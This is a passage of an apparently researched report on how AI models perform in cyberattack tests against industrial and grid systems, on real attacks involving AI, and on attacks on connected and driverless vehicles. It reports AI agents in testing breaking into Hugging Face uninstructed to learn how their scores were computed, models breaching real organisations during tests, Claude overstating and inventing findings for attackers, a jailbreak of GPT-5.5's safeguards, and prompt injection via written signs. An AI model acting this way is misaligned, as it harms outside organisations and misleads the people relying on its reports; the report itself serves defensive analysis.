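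GPT-5.5 did best on both kinds of task, solving 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. With detailed hints about the weaknesses, it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Claude Opus 4.7 came second inside the networks with 15.0%, not counting 12 trials in which it refused to continue. GPT-5.5's 31.7% isn't directly comparable with its 3 in 10 on The Last Ones, because the Fudan figure is the share of tasks solved, while AISI's is the share of attempts that completed a whole attack. The Fudan researchers also allowed only two hours per task.

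Some of the networks had antivirus software, false services that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them, and an AI playing a defender who reacted to suspicious activity. When the antivirus software removed something the agents had installed, the agents could often alter it and get back in. They were much worse at avoiding detection, and repeatedly triggered the false services' alarms and left warnings in the logs. They also put a lot of effort into machines with no weakness, and after taking over a useful machine, they often failed to search it for information that would have helped them get further.

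An attentive security team would have had many chances to catch these agents, but some teams miss warning signs. At the smaller Polish heat plant, for example, staff saw the turbine stop and blamed a contractor.

### Reaching the controls

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology. Mythos Preview failed to finish it in April, as did GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. Both got stuck on the ordinary computers that come before the control system, as The Decoder noted in GPT-5.5's case, so these attempts did not test their skill with industrial equipment. In May, the newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

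Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works largely for the US government, went further by using real equipment. Its laboratory in Virginia imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026), frontier models met all eight objectives. In the last test they found the arm, took control and moved it. The operators had told the models which ranges of network addresses to work in but gave them no engineering documents. In one run a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control zone.

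Firewalls and barriers between parts of the network slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, one controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a setting on the equipment itself blocked a remote motor start in one run. The models often found a way around these defences, but they relied mostly on the devices' normal functions and on unchanged default passwords. A carefully configured plant might therefore have resisted them better, though many plants are not configured that carefully.

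The result most relevant to the grid involved a protective relay, the kind of device that disconnects overloaded lines. A model recognised that the relay was important for safety and worked out a possible way to take control of it. Booz Allen (2026) does not report that the model did so, and the models had to pause for a person's approval before anything physical happened. The company had launched a product to defend against autonomous AI attackers a month earlier, so it gains if customers find the results alarming. Even so, the tests used real controllers, which makes them better evidence than tests on a purely simulated network.

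### Plans on paper

The highest success rates come from a study that required much less of the models. In October 2026 the security company Frenos published results from 16,980 tests of ten unnamed models against simulated water and power systems. The tests consisted of 13,884 single decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 simulated runs, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

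For the plans, Frenos gave each model a description of the target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the goal. The model had to put the actions in an order that would reach the goal, and the researchers then checked the plan in a simulation. Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* lists the scores:

| Models | Share of plans that worked |
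|---|---|
| Three best frontier models | 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% |
| Three other frontier models | 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best American open-weight model | 5.2% |

If Frenos divided the 2,520 attempts equally, each model made 252, and chance could move a score near 90% by three or four points. The order of the top three is therefore weak evidence of which is best, but the gap below them is far too large to be due to chance. Some of the lower-scoring models may have refused or lacked the skill, but outsiders cannot check because Frenos has not named the models.

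Frenos acknowledged that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A plan with either fault would fail at a real plant unless somebody repaired it. An experienced attacker could probably make the repairs and might mainly save time by using the plan. A novice probably could not, and so would gain less from these plans than a 90% score suggests. Frenos also acknowledged that the tests did not show an AI choosing a target or carrying out an attack without human direction. The company sells simulated attack tests for industrial sites, as CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog* describes, and its study promotes that product by publicizing the problem it addresses.

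### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating asserts

OpenAI rates its own models for dangerous abilities, and in September 2026 it gave GPT-6 Astra the first "Critical" rating in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra met this standard, and on 1 September it decided that Astra did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) added the condition that the model needs the right tools and access.

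Astra's "Critical" rating concerns software flaws. OpenAI's experts tested the model against web browsers and operating systems, and the system card's cybersecurity section lists no industrial controls among the targets. "Critical" refers to a level of ability that obliges OpenAI to add stronger safeguards. It does not refer specifically to critical infrastructure such as the grid, and the rating is not a finding that Astra could black out a region.

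The security-testing company Irregular tested Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, using current software and devices with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra found new flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser's program engine and a mobile device. It solved 39% of the challenges labelled hard but 30% of those labelled medium, so the labels are at best a rough guide to difficulty. It solved none in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

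That does not fit well with a definition that mentions well-protected systems. OpenAI does have its own evidence. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra took less than 12 hours to develop a working attack on the hardened core of an operating system. The attack lets someone who already has access to the machine gain more control over it, which is a lesser capability than breaking in from outside. The two organisations may also define "hardened" differently.

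Irregular's results on stealth are more reassuring. On tasks that test a model's ability to avoid detection, Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%. On long multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for the predecessor to 59% for Astra. If the same holds outside the laboratory, models are improving faster at attacking than at hiding. An attacker who needs to stay inside many utilities for months would benefit most from hiding.

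Planted flaws make an easier test than real ones. Booz Allen tested models on both, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Every model scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a real one in a large software library. The same report also says that Anthropic's models found the real flaw, and it doesn't explain the contradiction. Benchmarks built from old flaws can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI warned that this may have inflated Astra's perfect score on one such benchmark.

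### How far open-weight models trail

Developers restrict what the public can do with their strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking features, and Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) found that every American frontier developer it tested restricts autonomous attacks. But AISI's testers took six hours to find a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI later updated the safeguards. Attackers can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

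The time open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models is the time defenders have to prepare. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on short tasks. But on The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

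If the same delay applied from April 2026, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. AISI cautions against such forecasts because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, which open-weight developers may take longer to repeat. The gap also looks wider in Frenos' tests, where the best open-weight model scored 36.2% and the best frontier model 92.9%, but nobody can convert that difference into months without knowing which models earned those scores.

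The open-weight models are cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a full run on a range cost $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times. The extra attempts would help only if they didn't all stall at the same step, and they would give defenders more activity to notice.

### From an office network to a blackout

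Set against what a large blackout would require, the tests cover the early steps fairly well and the later ones not at all:

| Step | Best test result | Missing from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Get in from outside | 16% of web tasks solved without hints | Deceiving employees |
| Take over the office network | Whole attack completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Alert defenders |
| Reach the OT | 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, and all eight goals in the factory laboratory | A working utility and its staff |
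| Operate the equipment | A robotic arm moved, with human approval | Protective equipment that resists |
| Damage machines or start a cascade | None | Everything |
| Strike dozens of sites together | None | Everything |
| Keep the power off | None | Everything |

A robotic arm follows its controller's commands, but the effect of opening a switch on a grid depends on demand, spare capacity and how hundreds of relays react. An attacker has to predict all of this to cause more than a local outage. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on work by the security company Kaspersky to argue that engineering knowledge is the main limit on attackers. Kaspersky expects AI to weaken this limit, because industrial firms are entering their technical problems into public models, and attackers may eventually benefit from the accumulated information.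 Booz Allen's models made detailed plans without engineering documents, which suggests that general knowledge already provides some of what an attacker needs, at least in a small factory.

Researchers could test the fifth step safely. They could give a model a simulated grid, including its relays and operators, and have it look for a set of failures that would spread. The results would show whether AI can supply the power engineering expertise that attackers have lacked, but they would probably be too sensitive to publish in detail. The last two steps are harder to test because they involve many companies and thousands of people responding over days.

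Success rates on a single network are also weak evidence about a coordinated attack, where GovAI thinks the main difficulty lies. An attacker who needed to compromise 50 sites and succeeded in 3 of every 10 attempts, as on Cooling Tower, would have to try about 167 sites. About 117 attempts would fail, and any one of those failures could alert the whole industry. If 9 in 10 attempts succeeded, the attacker would need only about 56, with about six failures, so reliability matters more for a coordinated attack than a first success on a test range.

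Even a failed attack might interrupt a service, because industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected messages, as Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) explains in its account of the Frenos study. An agent that generates a lot of suspicious traffic would only get caught in an office network, but in a plant it might accidentally stop a pump or a turbine. Such an outage would usually be local, and staff could restart the equipment, but the attacker could cause it without understanding the plant.

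### The same abilities in defenders' hands

Attackers can't exploit a flaw that defenders have already repaired. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also launched an effort worth more than $100 million to secure important software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The Next Web credits Mythos with finding 10,000 critical flaws in May. OpenAI disclosed the operating-system flaws that Astra had found and requested patches. When AISI had several frontier models search a test copy of its own systems for flaws, every model found something worth fixing.

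Defenders can also rehearse attacks on industrial sites. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how Claude helped researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant much faster than they could have without Claude. A plant's owner can supply drawings, passwords and staff knowledge of the equipment, which an intruder would have to steal or guess.

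AI has been less useful for detecting intruders. In April 2026 the security company Simbian asked 11 models to find attacks in realistic records of computer activity, and none reached the pass mark without help, according to Security Today's *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026). Simbian has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI tools to defenders, and newer models may do better. But the result is plausible, because an attacker needs only one working route, while a defender has to find a few suspicious events among an enormous number of harmless ones.

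For utilities, fixing software flaws is harder than finding them. Finding 10,000 flaws in a month helps only if operators install the patches. Testing a patch on a control system may interrupt service, and many operators are short of staff and money. Their equipment may therefore stay vulnerable long after the software company releases a patch, and attackers can learn from the patch where to look.

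Frenos recommends that utilities separate networks more strictly, limit remote access and watch for unusual activity, none of which requires changing the controllers. In Booz Allen's laboratory, such barriers mostly delayed attacks, so their value depends on whether somebody is on duty to respond. In the fastest run Booz Allen described, that person would have had about 15 minutes.

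## Real attacks in which AI took part

Attackers have used AI to steal data from companies and governments, and at least once to look for a way into a water utility's operational technology (OT). No published investigation has found that AI helped anyone cause physical damage. In 2026, hackers stopped a water plant in Minnesota and overheated the refrigerators in hundreds of French shops, but AI is not known to have helped in either case.

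| Attack | Who acted | AI's documented part | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Most of the hands-on hacking | None reported |
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | Unknown | Writing tools, finding a route towards the OT | None reported |
| American industrial controllers, August 2026 | Unnamed | Writing attack scripts | None confirmed |
| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | Probably Iran | None established | One water plant stopped for a time |
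| French refrigeration, October 2026 | An Iranian military unit, according to France | None established | Spoiled food and at least 15 fires |

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that somebody was using its model Claude to break into other organisations' networks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded. It spent ten days mapping the operation, closing the attackers' accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

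People chose the targets, built the software that divided the work among many copies of Claude, and misled Claude into treating the job as legitimate security testing. The copies then explored the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. A person had to approve the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

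That percentage doesn't show how much more the spies achieved than they would have without AI. Anthropic's timings for two examples are more useful. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review. If the longer jobs needed the longer reviews, one person could in principle supervise between 18 and 30 such jobs at once. This suggests that AI can loosen the limit on coordination that GovAI describes, at least for attacks on ordinary office networks.

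In practice, supervision must have taken longer, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. A spy can check a password by trying it, but someone who relied on an invented description of a substation might not discover the error until the attack failed.

Anthropic is the source for nearly all of this. It could read the group's exchanges with Claude, which are strong evidence of what the model did, but it could not see the group's other work. It did not name the victims or publish the technical traces that security companies often share so others can search their own networks. It reported no attempt to reach industrial equipment, though chemical manufacturers were among the first targets.

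A state that already employs skilled hackers may gain mostly speed and labour from AI. The Mexican case is more informative about what AI does for an attacker who lacks the relevant knowledge.

### The Mexican water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to steal data from Mexican government agencies. The company Gambit Security recovered many of the attacker's files. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* describes a single hacker, while Live Science describes a small group. The stolen data reportedly included 195 million identities and tax records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the total must include duplicates, companies or people who have died. Claude ran about three-quarters of the remote commands on government computers, according to SC Media, but Cybersecurity Dive notes that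 the attacker broke into several of the victims' systems manually.

One of the targets was Monterrey's water and drainage utility, which serves roughly five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). The industrial security company Dragos helped Gambit investigate and examined more than 350 files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos describes the breach in *AI in the Breach*.

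The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and asked Claude to explore it. Within hours, Claude had picked out a server that connects the office network to the industrial equipment and rated it a valuable target, although the attacker had given it no information about industrial systems. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, assembled a list of likely passwords and tried them, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the industrial systems, and did not identify the attacker.

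A correct password would have given the attacker access, but that settles only the first of the four questions about a catastrophic attack. The server belonged to a system for monitoring and controlling equipment, so the attacker might have been able to change something. To cut off Monterrey's water for long, the attacker would also have needed to know which changes to make and how to stop the utility's staff from reversing them. Nothing in Dragos' account suggests that this person had planned to attack a water supply.

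AI saved the attacker a lot of programming. Claude wrote the main tool used inside the networks, a 17,000-line program, and fixed it as parts failed. Another tool went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. Dragos believes AI cut days or weeks of such work to hours. The techniques were already public, and Dragos saw no new ability to attack industrial equipment.

Dragos is more worried about who might now find such equipment. Far more hackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about OT, and Dragos expects AI to lead some of them to it. A thief who would once have ignored an unfamiliar server may now learn within hours that it leads to a water system. AI does help attackers in this way, but it helps them notice a target more than it helps with the engineering needed to cause a large outage.

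Dragos has been less careful in its advertising. Its *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* promotes the company's full analysis as the "first documented AI-assisted attack on an OT environment", but the company's own blog post describes a failed attempt. Dragos also sells the kind of monitoring it recommends to utilities. Even so, the evidence for AI's part is stronger than in the espionage case, because investigators outside the AI companies could examine the scripts.

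### The American warning of August 2026

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI to attack the Siemens S7 series, a widely used family of programmable logic controllers (PLCs) that run industrial equipment. The National Security Agency published the warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), with the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. The hackers were using AI to write attack scripts, which they disguised as ordinary monitoring software. They were most interested in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and farming, and commercial buildings.

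The agencies reported that the hackers had read data from controllers and written data to them. The agencies thought the hackers were probably studying facilities, refining their tools and preparing for later attacks. The advisory lists stopped processes, accidents and damaged machines only as things that "could" happen. The agencies did not name any victims, say how many controllers were affected or report that any machine had behaved differently.

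Writing to a controller is more serious than reading from it, because the controller may act on what is written. But a hacker can write a harmless value just to test a script. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* interprets the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed wave of destruction. Press coverage was sometimes more dramatic. The headline of TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* adds that the hackers were hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale", although the agencies had given no scale.

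The agencies claim that AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to write working scripts for industrial equipment. This is plausible and fits the Mexican case, but they offer no comparison with hackers who worked without AI. They also don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may have good reasons to protect their methods, but this secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the claim.

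The hackers relied on known flaws, weak or unchanged passwords and freely available software. The agencies mainly advise installing security updates, taking controllers off the internet and properly controlling access to them. These measures would work equally well whether an AI or a person had written the script.

### Thirty water systems in Minnesota

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. State officials counted a system as affected if investigators had confirmed malicious activity in its technology, even if its water service was not interrupted (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*).

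Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, described the most serious effects. According to McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, a water operator discovered on Monday morning that a pump at the treatment plant was not working. The attackers had shut down the controls for the well and the plant, so for a time the city had only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use as little water as possible for a few hours, but the attack did not affect water quality.

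Plymouth, which has about 80,000 people, lost communication with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but its crews kept the system running by hand. The Hacker News (2026) reports that South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept their services running, although Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response.

Braham's water tower gave staff time to find out what was wrong. A power company has no comparable store of electricity, so Minnesota's experience is only partly reassuring about power grids.

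Unnamed officials said US intelligence agencies had assessed that Iran was probably responsible for the cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). By 4 August the federal government had not officially confirmed this, and water companies in at least seven states had reported incidents, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026).

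US agencies had warned utilities in April in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which they updated four days before the Minnesota attack. But local water plants often lack the money and expertise to install updates, as Stengle and Tucker point out, so they are easy targets whether or not the attacker has AI. The EPA has also confirmed that attackers with ties to Iran disrupted equipment at some drinking water and wastewater systems, which is more than the agencies confirmed about the AI-written scripts in August.

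### Seven hundred overheated shops

The French attack did much more damage. Overnight on 11 October 2026, hackers remotely took over refrigeration equipment at about 700 sites, mostly supermarkets. They made it overheat and disabled the alarms that should have warned staff. Temperatures reached 50°C in some units. In ITPro's *French fridges hacked in country-wide supermarket attack*, the manager of one shop near Bordeaux says he learned of the attack at 4 a.m., when a delivery driver found the stock room flooded by sprinklers that the heat had set off.

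French officials counted at least 15 fires, according to Libnanews' *Cyberattaque des frigos* (2026), while press reports mention about 20. The head of Intermarché, one of the chains, expected losses of tens of millions of euros nationwide. A total of €30 million would average about €43,000 per site. An attack that locks office computers can cost its victims much more than one that starts fires. ITPro puts the cost of the 2025 ransomware attacks on two British retailers, M&S and the Co-op, at up to £440 million.

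Experts who examined the French attack thought it was easy to carry out. Kevin Tellier of the security company Synacktiv said "a 15-year-old kid could have done this", according to Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems*. The head of France's cybersecurity agency told the Senate that the equipment was directly exposed to the internet and had weak passwords, according to KultureGeek's *Piratage des frigos en supermarchés*. One manufacturer, Danfoss, said most of its affected products were too old to receive updates, according to Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). A week after the attack, investigators had found no evidence confirming that AI was used, according to Arab 48's *التحقيقات تكشف تفاصيل حادثة اختراق 700 متجر في فرنسا* (2026).

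On 9 November, France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and prosecutors requested international arrest warrants for its leaders. Their evidence includes traces of Persian, internet addresses in Iran and methods that investigators already associated with the unit. A news channel that French officials link to the unit also reported the sabotage on 13 October. Clubic's *Derrière les frigos piratés à 50 °C* (2026) cautions that hackers can disguise an internet address and that Iran usually denies such operations. It adds that US agencies blame the same group for breaking into at least 75 American industrial controllers in late 2023, many of them in the water sector.

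The number of sites is the most important detail for judging the risk to the grid. In one night the attackers struck as many targets as GovAI's catastrophic scenario might need. They could do this because a method that worked at one shop would work at the many others with similar exposed equipment. They also needed to go unnoticed for only a few hours, rather than months, at each site.

Large substations differ more from one another, and their owners don't usually leave the controls open to the internet. The nearest equivalent on a grid is probably the growing number of small power plants that owners manage remotely. Playtech's *Franța a găsit vinovații pentru atacurile cibernetice care au provocat incendii* reports that French investigators linked the same campaign to attacks on industrial equipment at small hydroelectric plants. Losing many such plants would not necessarily cause a blackout,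 and CERT Polska reached the same judgment about the wind and solar farms in Poland.

AI could widen the range of sites exposed to this type of attack. Without it, attackers do best where thousands of owners have bought the same product. An AI that quickly wrote a working script for each make of controller would let them attack poorly protected sites that use different equipment. The August advisory describes an early form of this, but nobody has publicly documented it at the scale of the French attack.

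### Attacks that nobody ordered

People chose to carry out all of these attacks, even if the Mexican attacker had not set out to find a water system. In July 2026, however, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without anyone asking them to. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test calculated their scores. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests.

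An AI can therefore carry out an attack without aiming to cause harm. The OpenAI agents attacked an outsider in order to do well in a test. An agent could similarly break into a power company in search of data or computing capacity and accidentally interrupt the electricity supply.

It is hard to say how likely that is, because the developers had given these agents hacking tasks and the tools for them. The breaches are therefore weak evidence about an agent that books travel or writes accounts. Hundreds of agents worked together, which is relevant to the coordination problem, but they had one target, not a whole industry. Nobody has reported that any of these breaches damaged physical infrastructure.

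### Which attacks become public

Published cases are a poor guide to how often attackers use AI. Victims have little reason to disclose an attack, because doing so may frighten customers and attract lawsuits. When The Hacker News reported on the Minnesota attack, only four of the cities had publicly described what happened to them. Almost eight months passed before the public learned that hackers had stopped the turbine at the second Polish heat plant.

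Even a victim who wants to help may not know whether AI was involved, because a script does not record who wrote it. A careful attacker would delete the oddities that made CERT Polska suspect a language model in one Polish attack. Gambit could tell because it had the Mexican attacker's files, and Anthropic because it had records of what the spies asked Claude to do. An attacker who uses an open-weight model leaves no such records with a developer. The Iranian unit that France accuses may also have used a chatbot, but the attack was simple enough to carry out without one.

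Companies decide which of the known cases to publish, and they have reasons both to publicize and to withhold them. A security company gets more attention for reporting an attack by AI than for reporting one that relied on a guessed password. An AI developer can show that it is vigilant by exposing misuse, but it may prefer not to advertise the worst examples. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 actor labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, so the cases that become famous are a small selection. Other developers may search less thoroughly or publish less, which would make criminal use of Claude seem unusually common.

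Incident databases have the same biases. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, is a machine-written summary based on a news article. A count of such entries reflects publicity as much as attacks, and several articles about one break-in can look like independent confirmation even when they all rely on the same security company.

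The record of physical damage is probably more complete than the record of AI use. A long blackout in a large city would be investigated even if the utility objected, so the absence of any known case caused by AI is fairly good evidence that none has happened yet. The absence of known cases is weaker evidence that AI has caused no small incidents. If the pump in Braham had been the only one to stop that weekend, the operator might reasonably have assumed it had a mechanical fault.

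## Experiments and incidents with connected and driverless vehicles

Warnings about hijacked vehicles can refer to very different events. An attacker might take over one car's controls, as researchers did with a Jeep in 2015, or misuse the internet services that a manufacturer uses to unlock and locate its customers' cars. An attacker might also deceive a driving system by changing what its cameras see, or stop or misdirect a whole fleet through the servers that manage it. Researchers have found ways into remote services that covered millions of cars, but tested them on only a few. Whole groups of driverless cars have stopped in traffic, but no one has shown that an attacker was involved.

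### Millions of cars behind one website

In June 2024 the security researcher Sam Curry and his colleagues found that they could access key functions of a Kia if they knew its number plate. Curry's *Hacking Kia* reports that the attack took about 30 seconds and worked on any car with the necessary hardware, whether or not the owner subscribed to Kia's online service. According to SC Media's *Researchers hacked Kia cars armed with only license plate numbers*, an attacker could track the car, unlock it, start the engine and sound the horn. The functions listed did not include steering or brakes.

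BroBible's *Hackers Figured Out How To Control Millions Of Kia Cars*, which relays reporting by Wired, says a flaw exposed millions of cars to hackers. That number is plausible, since Kia sells around 800,000 cars a year in the United States alone. Kia took about two months to fix the flaw, according to InsideEVs' *Hackers Get Keys to Any Kia With Just A License Plate*, and there is no known case of anyone using it maliciously.

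That November, Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar weakness at Subaru that exposed the company's connected cars in the United States, Canada and Japan (Curry, *Hacking Subaru*). They could start, stop, lock and unlock a car, and retrieve a year of its location history, accurate to within five metres. "Stop" here probably means switching off a remotely started engine, not halting a moving car. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of their report (Paganini, 2025, *Subaru Starlink flaw allowed experts to remotely hack cars*).

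Both companies could make the repair on their own servers, so owners did not have to install anything. The repair times are still a poor guide to how long a criminal could have used the flaws, because a criminal would not have reported them. The most likely victims would have been people whose cars a thief wanted to steal or whose movements a stalker wanted to follow. The potential for mass disruption depends less on the number of exposed cars than on the functions an attacker can reach, and none of the functions these flaws exposed would have stopped traffic.

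### Signs that fool a camera

An attacker can deceive a driving system without network access. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues altered a stop sign so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, misread it as a speed limit sign. They filmed the sign from a moving car and gave the images to the classifier, which was not controlling any vehicle.

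Two years later the security company McAfee tested a real car. A 2016 Tesla misread an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph and began to speed up, with a person at the wheel ready to brake. Newer camera systems did not make the mistake.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues then tested published attacks on the sign-reading systems of several cars on sale. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function in a particular car, but few worked on other cars. One reason is that many commercial systems store a sign once they have recognised it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker has to prevent the system from recognising it even once before the car passes. If the attack works on 95% of images and the camera takes 60 on the approach, the chance that it works on all 60 is below 5%, assuming independent errors. Storing signs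 also makes fake-sign attacks easier, because one false detection is enough.

Vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together, can treat a written instruction in the street as a command. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed such instructions in driving scenes and also tested them on a small robotic car.

| Year | System tested | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
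| 2018 | Image classifier | Video from a moving car, analysed separately | Wrong in about 85% of pictures |
| 2020 | Tesla built in 2016 | Production car | Began to speed up, no overall success rate |
| 2025 | Sign readers of several makers | Production cars | Up to 100% for one function, much lower overall |
| 2025 | Vision-language driving model | Driving scenes on a computer | 81.8% |
| 2025 | Vision-language model | Small robotic car | Over 87% |

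The high rates at the bottom of the table come from research systems. Some Chinese carmakers, including Li Auto, already sell cars in which a vision-language model advises the driving software, but there seems to be no public demonstration that a written sign can take control of one. Driverless taxis can also check signs against other information. Jacobs explains in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo, the largest American operator and a sister company of Google, compares readings from cameras, radar and laser sensors with a detailed map. A map can reveal that a familiar stop sign is missing, but it is less useful against a false roadworks sign, because real roadworks might have started that morning.

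A deceptive sign affects only the cars that pass it, so an attacker who wanted to affect cars across a city would need people to put up signs all over it. Tampering with signs was dangerous long before cars had cameras, and a person who wants to cause a crash at one junction does not need AI.

### San Francisco without traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights there went dark. Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Its software treats a junction with dark traffic lights as one where everyone must stop and take turns, but a car sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go.

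Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog that delayed replies. The company had set up these checks when its fleet was much smaller. It suspended the service, told the cars to pull over and later changed their software to make them cross such junctions more decisively.

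Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its whole fleet, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail, puts the fleet at more than 2,500 cars, or about 36 for each staff member on duty. If 300 cars request help at once and each reply takes one minute, the last car waits more than four minutes. Meanwhile, it may block other cars that then need help too.

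CBS News also blames the loss of mobile signal, which cut cars off from the company. Both explanations may be right, because a power cut can leave more cars needing help and make it harder for the company to respond. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a signal but that regulators required a connection.

Most cars pulled over, but there were 63 reported cases of Waymos stopped in junctions. Waymo declined to tell regulators how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret, according to SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026). A city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, said some of the stalled cars had hindered emergency vehicles heading to the burning substation. If so, cars stalled by the power cut delayed the response to it, much as in the fictional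 cascade of 2028.

Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. To clear cars from at least four junctions, officers had to move them or call Waymo or a tow truck, Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that regulators should demand proof that the cars can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cut power and mobile signal across the region and block some of the roads that ambulances need.

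### The same mistake in several cities

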